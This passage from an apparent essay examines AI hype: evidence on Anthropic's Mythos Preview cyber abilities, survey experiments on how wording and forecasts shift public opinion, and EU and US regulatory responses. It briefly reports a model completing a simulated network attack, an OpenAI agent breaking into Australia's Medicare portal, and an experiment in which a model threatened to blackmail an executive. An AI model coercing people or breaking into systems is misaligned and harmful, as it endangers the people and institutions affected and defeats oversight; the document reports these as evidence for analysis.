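Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, passed on one first impression that the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. That complaint was fair at the time, but the AI Security Institute, a British government body, already had access. It tested the model on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and that no previous model had completed them all. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be between about 11% and 60%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could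 not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) compiled the public evidence. On an index built from about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI also checked the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good, and found it roughly true of an early version of Mythos Preview that some testers had used, but not of the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners.

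The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had begun searching much harder, with Anthropic paying for much of the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. When Mythos Preview was tested on curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, curl's maintainers received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl is an especially hard case because people had audited it heavily. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

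Anthropic's central claim therefore survived, though the evidence was much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Anthropic itself reported one of the more sceptical findings. During the first weeks of internal use, people had claimed that the model had independently made major contributions to research. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood", as quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Reporters should expect to make the same mistake, since even people at an AI company can be too impressed by a model they use every day.

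### Dismissing abilities that proved real

Reporters can also understate what a model can do. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, led with the limits found in the British test. The article correctly reported that the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would defeat a well-defended system. But according to its summary, the model "struggles more with complex, real‑world attack chains", although the institute had just seen it become the first model to complete one. The institute also reported that the model could not finish a second simulation, of industrial equipment. Epoch AI notes that the version Anthropic gave to its partners later completed that simulation in three of ten attempts.

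Older dismissals of AI capabilities have held up less well. In 2022, Hiltzik relayed Bender's warning against treating something in the form of a human product as equal to the real thing, and applied it to claims that AI had "composed software". He wrote that a system might copy the form of a program but lacked the specifications that make one work. A reporter could have settled this by asking a programmer to run the code. A 2023 profile in TIME praised Bender as a myth-buster and quoted her view that expecting a system to learn something absent from its training data was "expecting magic". On a plain reading, that claim was too strong, because the proofs models have produced for open problems cannot have been in their training data.

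Kapoor and Narayanan include unjustified claims about future progress in their list of 18 mistakes. Their example is a 2021 New York Times prediction that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". They objected that the Times gave no evidence. ChatGPT came out two months after they published the list, but their objection still holds, because a guess can turn out to be right. Someone who says software will never hold a conversation should also give evidence, though none of the 18 mistakes covers unjustified claims that AI cannot do something.

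Some of their other rules need updating. They tell reporters not to describe AI as acting without human supervision, but a reporter who followed that rule in 2026 could not have accurately described how an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The reason behind the rule still holds, and the story should say that OpenAI built and ran the agent. They also discourage comparisons with human skill, but such comparisons were essential in the breast-screening studies. These comparisons mislead when the reporter leaves out the task, as CNN did with "diagnosing disease".

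Reporters can ask the same six questions about a dismissal. A critic who calls a model useless should be able to name the task, the version and the number of attempts. *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* responds to critics who thought Wiblin's explainer, made days after the announcement, had been too alarmist. In it, Wiblin gave a 50% chance that the abilities had been overstated. That estimate is more useful than a confident verdict either way, provided the journalist revisits the question when better evidence arrives.

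### What limits reporters

Epoch AI published its review 65 days after Anthropic's announcement, but most reporters have to publish within hours, too soon to repeat an evaluation. They can still ask how many attempts the company made and call one specialist with no stake in the answer. If the company won't give the number, they can report that. An editor can also schedule a follow-up article for when outside results are due.

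Most journalists aren't familiar enough with AI, according to *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, and Schellmann, Sen and Kapoor write in the Pulitzer Center's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence* that many struggle to cover it fairly. The claims have also become more specialised. A general reporter could test LaMDA in 2022 by asking it about climate change, as Tiku did, but cannot judge a proof in coding theory or an attack on an operating system. Lean certificates help because a reporter who doesn't understand a proof can still ask whether it has passed the checker.

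Companies decide who gets to try an unreleased model. Much of the early accounts of Mythos Preview came from partners such as Amazon Web Services, which received free use of the model and also sells access to it. The partners' engineers knew things that outsiders did not, but by the standard of Vicsek and colleagues they had a stake in the product. The curl maintainers' report was valuable because it was much less flattering.

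Some news organisations have business deals or legal disputes with the AI companies they cover. In 2024, News Corp, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, agreed to let OpenAI use its articles, and the Washington Post made a deal with OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles without permission, then licensed its work to Amazon in 2025. A publisher might go easy on an AI company whose money it depends on, or be too harsh on one it is suing for damages.

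Such an influence is difficult to show. The Wall Street Journal was already the most positive of the three papers in 2021 and 2022, before any of these agreements, so positive coverage there today would be weak evidence of it. Researchers could code each paper's articles from before and after its deal, and compare its coverage of its partner with its coverage of rival AI companies. Until someone does, a newspaper can at least mention the deal or lawsuit in every article about the company concerned.

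## Whether hype changes public opinion

Gebru and Mitchell's last premise is about the people who read exaggerated coverage. They argued that hype distracts the public from the harms AI already causes and moves blame from companies to their products. Researchers can test both claims by giving random groups of people different texts and asking everyone the same questions. They have run a number of these experiments in recent years, but have varied quite different things:

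- human-like wording, such as writing that a model "thinks"
- forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive
- promised benefits, such as better health care or lower energy use
- warnings, from fake campaign videos to human extinction

If hype means claims that go beyond the available evidence, none of these is automatically hype, although people often use the word for all of them. A company can exaggerate in dry technical language, and a newspaper can report a solid result in words that suggest the software has a mind. A warning is also hype if it credits software with abilities that nobody has shown it to have.

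### Human-like wording

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed test of wording. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five packets, each seven or eight pages long. After the researchers removed people who did badly on a reading test, 815 remained.

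Four of the packets came from neutral explanatory articles, two about language models and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch. For each technology, Hou and colleagues edited the same articles into a human-like version and a plain one. The human-like packet on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the plain one referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The edits also changed who was acting, so that recommendation systems "power" people's experiences in one version and companies use algorithms in the other. The fifth packet, "Doomsday", collected warnings about catastrophic AI risks, including an experiment in which a model threatened to blackmail an executive.

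People who were about to read the packet describing language models in human-like terms already rated AI's effect on society 0.36 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who were about to read the plain one. The gap was still 0.36 points after the reading. If the researchers had asked only afterwards, they might have attributed the gap to the wording.

Human-like wording had little or no immediate effect. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, expectations that it will replace doctors and teachers, and confidence in safety testing. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether people expect AI to be as good as human teachers. Among readers of the human-like packet on language models, the share who expected this rose from 30% to 34%. Critics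 worry about this sort of inflated expectation, but one inconclusive result among 13 outcomes is not surprising.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga, Bender and colleagues described fictitious AI products to 954 people in either human-like or plain terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms, although the effect seemed to depend on the product and the kind of wording.

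Machine-like wording may raise trust more than human-like wording. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people in Germany a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Some versions described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, some as precise and objective, and some as neither. In articles that stressed the risks of AI, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale. The human-like description raised it by 0.28 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In articles that stressed progress, the machine-like description made no difference.

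The three researchers also had 868 people talk to a chatbot. Some talked to Kai, which had a human picture and a warm style, and others to InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and a factual style. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai, by about half a point out of seven, but did not trust it more. Product design therefore seems more able than a newspaper's choice of verbs to make people treat software as a companion, and toning down press releases would not change the effect of design.

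### What a Bayes factor adds

Ordinary significance tests are poor at showing that something has no effect, because a result that is not significant may mean either that the wording had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The first hypothesis is that the wording has no effect, and the second is that it has some effect, in either direction, of roughly a size the researchers choose in advance.

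Let d be the estimated effect, s its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty), and τ the size of effect to expect if wording matters. In a simple version, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is:

BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/s²) × e^(−d²τ² / (2s²(s² + τ²)))

Suppose τ is 0.25 and s is 0.04. An estimate of 0.01 gives a factor of about 6, so the data are about six times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. An estimate of 0.12 gives a factor of about 0.08, so the data are about 13 times as likely if the wording has an effect. Hou and colleagues treated factors above 3 as moderate evidence, those above 10 as strong evidence, and those between one-third and 3 as inconclusive. A small experiment has a large s, which usually leaves the factor near 1, so the method can distinguish "no effect" from "not enough data".

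The answer depends on τ, which Hou and colleagues set at one-eighth of the width of each scale. When they halved τ and analysed each technology separately, the number of outcomes that favoured no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. None switched to favouring an effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a moderate effect but much weaker evidence against a very small one. Hou and colleagues point out that even small effects could matter when so many people read about AI.

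### Who gets the blame

One group of questions bears directly on the 2022 argument. Participants read short stories in which somebody used AI and harm followed, then ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). In one story, a business sent a customer a report that contained serious AI mistakes, and the customer lost a lot of money.

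If human-like wording moved blame onto the product, the AI's average rank would move towards 1 and the developer's towards 3. The developer's average rose from 2.06 to 2.09 among readers of the human-like packet on language models and from 1.97 to 2.01 among readers of the plain one, so blame for the developer fell very slightly, and by almost the same amount, in both groups. Across both technologies, the Bayes factors in favour of no effect were 6.4 for developers, 7.3 for the AI and 6.7 for users. Someone who initially thought that no effect and an effect of the size the researchers tested for were equally likely would now be about 86% confident that the wording had no effect on blame for developers.

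This result counts against Gebru and Mitchell, but the study tested a mild form of their claim. They worried about products that people believe are sentient. The packets described models as thinking and understanding, which is now ordinary newspaper language, and nobody had to believe that a model was conscious. The answer options also overlapped a little. A restaurant that runs a chatbot could count as the user or the deployer, so people who blamed the restaurant may have given different rankings.

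In every group, people on average blamed the user most, the developer next and the AI least. This is partly because the user set out to spread false information in a few of the stories. But it suggests that a company hoping to escape blame may gain more by shifting it to users, for example with a notice telling them to check everything, than by pointing to its model's supposed mind.

### Forecasts of powerful AI

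Forecasts are closer to what most people mean by AI hype. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports a sample of 2,440 adults, including a control group that saw no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment caused by technology but did not change their support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

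Forecasts of earlier disruption did not generally cause more alarm. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that in Menon and Zhang's March 2024 survey, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than a forecast of disruption two years away. If so, people were discounting the forecasts that sounded most like hype. They may take such forecasts more seriously now that they have seen much stronger models.

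The result is awkward for companies as well as critics. Some AI executives say they talk about rapid progress so that society can prepare, but in this experiment, hearing that little time was left did not make people want more preparation.

### Promised benefits

Gebru and Mitchell worried mostly about the promotion of AI. One fear is that people who hear enough about what AI will do for them will stop wanting to regulate it, but there is only slight evidence for this.

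Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave each of 2,142 Americans a short text on how AI could save energy, a text on how much energy it uses, or no text. The positive text raised people's opinion of AI's environmental effect by 20.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

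According to the paper's summary, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the figures are less definite. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies fell by 4.2 points, from an average of about 42, but the drop was not statistically significant, even on a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. The positive message from a news outlet lowered support by 6.0 points, which was significant on that test, but the effect of the message from a scientist was not. Negative messages raised support by 5.4 points.

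Positive messages had a much larger effect on spending. They raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, which makes sense because the text was about energy use in buildings. They also raised willingness to pay for a premium chatbot by 8.0 points, although a chatbot has almost nothing in common with a heating system except that companies sell both as AI. Good news about one AI product therefore seems to help sell another, which is a reason to worry about general claims. A company could report a task result accurately and still benefit when readers confuse one AI product with another.

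A longer article on a wider range of benefits did not reduce support for regulation either. In May 2024, another team surveyed 3,165 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of about 400 words. One article said AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education, and the other stressed its dangers in the same areas. On seven-point scales, the positive article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the negative one lowered them by 0.80. The positive article did not significantly change support for federal regulation, but the negative one raised it by 0.21 points.

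These estimates are less certain because the researchers removed people who spent under 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group, which had no article. The groups they compared may therefore have differed slightly in how carefully people read, as well as in what they read.

In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people read just one sentence about AI. Support for developing it was 59% after a sentence about social progress, 55% after one about a Pandora's box of dangers, and 58% among people who read neither. Pictures of robots and menacing film characters made no difference. Whole articles seem to change opinions more than single sentences do, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

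### Warnings and distraction

Since 2022, the argument about distraction has moved from AI sentience to human extinction. Critics say that talk of AI destroying humanity takes attention away from biased software and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

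Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The critics' best evidence comes from the second study, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for testing many hypotheses. The third study, which had more participants, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. In the first study, these headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms.

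People in all the groups of the third study also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. The public still seems to be aware of bias and misinformation, even just after reading about existential threats.

But people rating risks don't have to choose between them. They can give both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings. Extinction could crowd out bias on those agendas without changing any reader's opinion. Hoes and Gilardi's results are strong evidence against distraction among the public, but little evidence either way about editors and officials.

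The "Doomsday" packet also changed opinions. After reading it, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The Bayes factor for the first change was over 147,000, so the experiment could detect an effect. This makes the absence of an effect from human-like wording more convincing, although only 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet and the researchers compared them with their own earlier answers.

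Reading the warnings may also have made people more afraid of losing control of AI, though Hou and colleagues classed this result as inconclusive. The questions about losing control were more extreme after the reading than before it, so agreement fell in every group, by 0.14 points among people who read the warnings and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups. Comparing the groups with each other would be a better test than comparing answers to two different sets of questions.

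Warnings about a particular misuse of AI can increase support for drastic measures. For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2025), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke told one group of people how political campaigns use AI to deceive voters, for instance with fake videos. In this group, 38% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should be paused, compared with 29% of a group that received no information. Each group had about 500 people, so the true difference is probably between 3 and 15 percentage points.

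The same researchers then recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. They told some of them that candidates of one party had used AI deceptively, and gave the others no information. The news did not make any of the three groups like the guilty party significantly less, but Democrats became more likely to support halting AI, whichever party was to blame. This resembles the shift of blame that Gebru and Mitchell described, since Democrats turned against the technology more than against the candidates who chose to deceive people. Party loyalty is a more obvious reason than human-like language for forgiving a candidate, though it doesn't explain the independents' response. A halt would also hurt AI companies, so support for one hardly helps them avoid responsibility.

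### The results together

The table gives one or two main results from each of these experiments.

| Study | What the researchers varied | People | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Human-like or plain product descriptions | 954 | Trust in the product | No overall difference |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or plain wording | 718 | Blame for the developer | Bayes factor of 6.4 for no effect |
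| Hou and colleagues | Warnings of catastrophe | 97 | Opinion of AI's effect on society | −0.40 on a 5-point scale |
| Silva Luna and colleagues | Machine-like wording in an article on risks | 862 in the whole experiment | Trust in a chatbot | +0.48 on a 7-point scale |
| Menon and Zhang | Forecasts for 2026, 2030 or 2060 | 2,440 | Support for policies on job losses | No detectable effect |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental benefits or costs of AI | 2,142 | Support for regulation, from −100 to 100 | −4.2 for benefits (not significant), +5.4 for costs |
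| Mock news articles, 2024 | General benefits or risks of AI | 3,165 | Support for regulation | No significant effect for benefits, +0.21 on a 7-point scale for risks |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about existential risk | 3,000, then 4,800 | Perceived impact of present harms | −0.42, then +0.11, on a 10-point scale (neither significant after correction) |
| Jungherr and colleagues | News of deceptive campaign uses | 1,985 | Support for halting AI | From 29% to 38% |

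The effects were measured on different scales, but they can be roughly compared as percentages of each scale's width. The negative texts lowered people's opinion of AI by 10 to 15%, while the positive texts raised it by 7 to 10%. Support for regulation moved by only about 2 to 4%. Reading about a subject changes people's opinion of it more easily than it changes what they want the government to do.

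A text's claims about AI mattered more than whether it used verbs normally used for people. Bad news also had more effect than good news in both experiments that tested matching texts of each kind. Neither pattern fits the idea that promotional hype makes the public relaxed about regulation. A company that wanted less regulation would be more likely to hurt its cause by warning about its own technology than to help it by making promises.

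### One text after years of headlines

Each of these experiments gave people a text and questioned them in the same sitting. Real hype reaches people over years, through advertisements, films, friends and the products themselves. Jungherr and colleagues think their short descriptions may underestimate the effect of repeated and more emotional coverage. But an experiment can also exaggerate the effect, because it makes people read something they would normally scroll past, shows them no opposing view and asks for their opinion before they have had time to forget. Nobody can tell from these studies which problem is bigger, because none of them contacted people again a month later.

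The control groups had also been exposed to hype. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, 89% of participants had already used a chatbot, and they had almost certainly read that AI "thinks". The experiment therefore measured the effect of reading seven or eight more pages. If human-like language had already changed people's views by 2023, a comparison in 2026 could find no effect even if the earlier change was large. A better test would need people who have heard little about AI, or a new technology that the press has not yet described.

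Comparisons between countries can cover longer exposure to hype, but they are hard to interpret. Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026) reports that Americans are considerably more sceptical about AI than people in most other countries. Many of the companies that make the boldest claims are American, yet years of such claims have evidently not made the American public enthusiastic. Experts partly blame the lack of a clear public vision of AI's benefits, and contrast the United States with countries such as China, Japan and India, which tie AI more closely to particular national problems. Gebru and Mitchell might favour that explanation, since it suggests that people respond better to specific uses than to grand promises. But these countries also differ in their politics, economies and trust in government.

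Most participants in these studies were Americans who take online surveys for money. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 61% were under 40 and Democrats far outnumbered Republicans. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the effect could differ among older people or those who never use AI. Citizens' answers also don't show how officials would react to the same claims.

### The comparison nobody has made

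None of these experiments compares a general claim with a task result and its limitations. Gebru and Mitchell were asking companies and journalists to make that choice, so this comparison matters most to their argument.

Silva Luna and colleagues came closest to testing this. All their readers learned about a chatbot's result on one task, answering patients. Some then read about its benefits, while others read about uncertainty, possible harm and who would be accountable. When the article described the chatbot in neither warm nor technical language, trust was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale among those who read about benefits. So readers seem to take account of caveats. But no group read a general claim, such as that AI now understands medicine, and the caveats did not include failure rates that a reader could use.

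*The hype effect* varied the amount of exaggeration, which most of the other experiments did not. Its 622 American participants watched a video about self-driving cars or finance with no hype, a little or a lot. The amount of hype had little direct effect on how credible they found scientists. There were ten videos, so only about 62 people saw each one. The researchers measured trust in the people reporting on AI and did not test whether exaggeration made viewers overestimate the technology.

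A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could use the breast-screening study from Britain and give each group one of four texts:

- an unrelated article
- a claim that AI now reads scans better than doctors
- the result that the software found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%
- the same result with its limitations, including that hospitals had to reset the software's cut-off for newer images

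Everyone would then guess how well the software would do at another hospital and on a different disease, and say who would be responsible for a missed cancer and whether the law should require independent tests. The guesses about another disease would be especially useful because they would show whether a specific result stops people from assuming that the software can do everything. Brodeur and colleagues' work on thermostats suggests that it might not.

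If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, the researchers would need about 900 people in each of the four groups to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 points. The total, about 3,600, is far fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researchers should question the same people again after a month, when many will have forgotten the percentages and some may remember only that AI beat the doctors.

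## Whether hype changes what regulators do

Officials read the same headlines as everyone else, but they also have advisers, meet company executives and answer for the rules they write. Evidence about how they react to exaggerated claims comes mostly from surveys, documents and case histories.

### Routes from hype to policy

Hype could affect policy in at least four ways. An official may repeat a company's forecast and plan around it. A government with too few experts may rely on a company's experts and adopt the company's assumptions along with their advice. Alarmed voters may demand new laws. Politicians who fear their country is falling behind may drop rules they think would slow its companies.

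A single announcement can push regulators in both directions, because alarm tends to produce stricter rules and fear of falling behind tends to produce weaker ones. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview made officials worry about hacking, the White House prepared an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. President Trump cancelled its release, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness, and signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

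The influence of hype on regulators is hard to test because someone who already believes hype matters can attribute a strict law to panic and a lax one to lobbying. A fair test requires predicting whether hype will make rules stricter or looser, or tracing a particular claim to a particular decision.

### The European Parliament's narratives

Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the stories policymakers tell themselves about AI are central drivers of law. The European Parliament is a good place to look for evidence of whether hype can change those stories, because ChatGPT appeared while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act.

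Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 to identify their narratives, including which actors appeared as heroes or beneficiaries. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from Goldmann's German institute, reports that the narratives hardly changed, even after ChatGPT's release. Throughout the period, the documents expressed confidence in AI's potential and in governments' ability to control it effectively, and called for coordinated regulation. They also covered global competition in AI and its use in security and surveillance.

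The narratives stayed the same, which counts against the idea that the excitement of 2022 and 2023 gave the European Parliament a new way of thinking about AI. But the law changed a good deal. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and the law that Parliament approved in 2024 did. ChatGPT probably made such rules more urgent, although governments had begun discussing them before it came out. A belief that Europe can govern AI is compatible with almost any list of obligations, so a study of narratives can miss the changes that matter most to a developer.

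Stable narratives also don't show that Parliament was free of hype, because its confidence in AI's potential may already have been too high in 2020. The study ends in 2024, before the Commission proposed weakening some of the rules.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

American local officials became more supportive of AI regulation between 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from an already high 75% to 84%.

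The researchers drew a new random sample each year, but sampling error alone cannot explain the rise, because its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 24 points. A change in the mix of parties cannot explain it either, because the second sample contained slightly more Republicans, who were less keen on regulation.

The cause of the rise is much harder to establish. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival products came out between the two surveys. Officials could try these products or read accounts, accurate or exaggerated, of what they could do. They also heard well-known scientists warn about AI and saw other governments starting to regulate it. All of this happened to everyone at about the same time, so no group of officials saw the products but missed the hype. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences.

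The officials' other answers make it less likely that companies' promises persuaded them, since persuaded officials should have become more hopeful. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Alarm fits these answers better, though some of it may have been a reasonable response to much better software.

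Support for regulation also does not guarantee that laws will pass. Most of the officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half felt too poorly informed to make them. State legislators, who had more power to act, introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before. Only 14 became law that year, and many of these dealt with specific problems such as deepfakes in political advertising.

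### Von der Leyen's forecast

It is easier to trace a single statement than a change in opinion. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, delivered in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said: "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." By May, she was using "we" instead of "some" for this expectation. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added: "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

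The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to find out the basis for Ursula von der Leyen's comments on superintelligence. According to Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, the group said the Commission had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies sell AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use.

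MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that the scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement in November. The number of signatories soon passed 200. They wrote that the executives' claims were "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science", and asked the Commission to seek impartial evidence. The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

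The Commission's reply is more careful than von der Leyen's speech. Approaching human reasoning is different from reaching it, but she had still said "we expect this to happen", and the Commission left out the date in its explanation.

The year in question is now almost over. Models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open, but none of the models Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for employees. The word "approach" easily covers these mixed results, so the forecast that the scientists wanted retracted was roughly right.

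The scientists were still right that the statement was hype when von der Leyen made it, because remarks by three heads of AI companies were a weak basis for saying what the EU expected. The executives had probably seen results that the scientists had not, so their remarks were worth considering. But nobody outside the companies could check those results, and the executives would have had reason to sound confident whatever they had seen. The Commission could have asked them for test results, or kept the word "some".

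The forecast also seems to have had little effect on the policy in the speech. Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, because planners had allocated 90% of the current one in advance. She cited war, floods and the pandemic as well as AI. Her argument would be just as strong without the sentence about human reasoning, since planners need flexibility whenever they can't predict what will happen.

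### Whether hype captured the EU's rules

Critics think the sentence was part of a pattern. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who helped write the letter to von der Leyen, point out in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the Commission's AI Continent plan describes the next models as expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Under another strategy, organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. The two researchers also object to the cost, citing about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own chatbot and plans to triple Europe's data centre capacity.

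The plan's wording is good evidence that company language reached official documents. But it supports spending on AI, and offers little evidence about whether hype weakened any rule. The chatbot costs little, and the nearly €200 million in cloud contracts that Shrishak and Birhane also mention covers 2020 to 2024, so much of it must predate the boom. The data centres are a far bigger commitment, and are the strongest case for exaggerated forecasts having affected policy. They may still turn out to be a good investment, given how much the models have improved.

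In *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, law professor Hannah Ruschemeier (2026) describes epistemic capture, in which companies gain influence over regulators by producing most of the knowledge the regulators need. Universities and small firms cannot match the research departments of the largest companies. Officials then hear that AI means innovation, that innovation is always good and that regulation prevents it.

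Ruschemeier's main example is the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. One change would let developers use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to develop and operate AI systems. Ruschemeier argues that this exception could cover a program that makes deepfakes but not a simpler algorithm for life-saving medical research. The package would also delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses.

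Ruschemeier also gives a more ordinary explanation for the delay. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the private bodies writing those standards missed their August 2025 deadline, and hype was not the cause. Postponing a rule may be reasonable when nobody knows how to comply with it, though temporary guidance was another option.

If hype had been the main cause of the delay, the rules on the most heavily promoted products, general-purpose models, should have been delayed most. But the Commission gained its powers to enforce those rules on schedule in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it was also adding 38 people to the office that monitors the models' developers. No outcome could count against the capture theory if its defenders attributed this strictness to hype about dangerous models and the delay elsewhere to hype about innovation.

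The exception for sensitive data is harder to dismiss because it favours AI over other software. But ordinary lobbying could still be the cause, since companies want more data whether or not anyone exaggerates what their products can do. Ruschemeier agrees that geopolitical tensions, new political majorities and economic trends also contributed to the changes, but doesn't estimate how much was due to hype.

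Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, argue that the EU's approach from 2019 to 2025 copied Silicon Valley's belief in technology as the answer to social problems. If that belief was already shaping policy in 2019, the boom after ChatGPT did not create it.

The claim about expertise has better support. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most leading third-party organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. A regulator in that position has to depend on foreign testers or the developers.

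Companies can also influence advice without hype. In June 2026, Transparency International EU and three other groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment of its AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens. *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) notes that Siemens has a considerable stake in the AI market. An adviser with such a conflict of interest could favour industry while describing the technology accurately.

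Researchers could investigate the Omnibus the way the Irish campaigners investigated one sentence of a speech. They could request the papers behind each proposed change, compare its wording with what companies had submitted, and check whether officials relied on claims about what AI can do or on complaints about cost and paperwork. The findings would support the theory that hype was responsible only if officials had relied on exaggerated claims about AI.

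### Governments after the Mythos announcement

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials had less time to think in this case, and governments began reacting before most of the outside evidence was public. The claim later held up fairly well, especially on exploiting flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
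|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned bank chiefs about the model |
| 15 April | British ministers | Urged businesses to improve basic security |
| 15 May | British Treasury and financial regulators | Warned about the hacking abilities of leading models |
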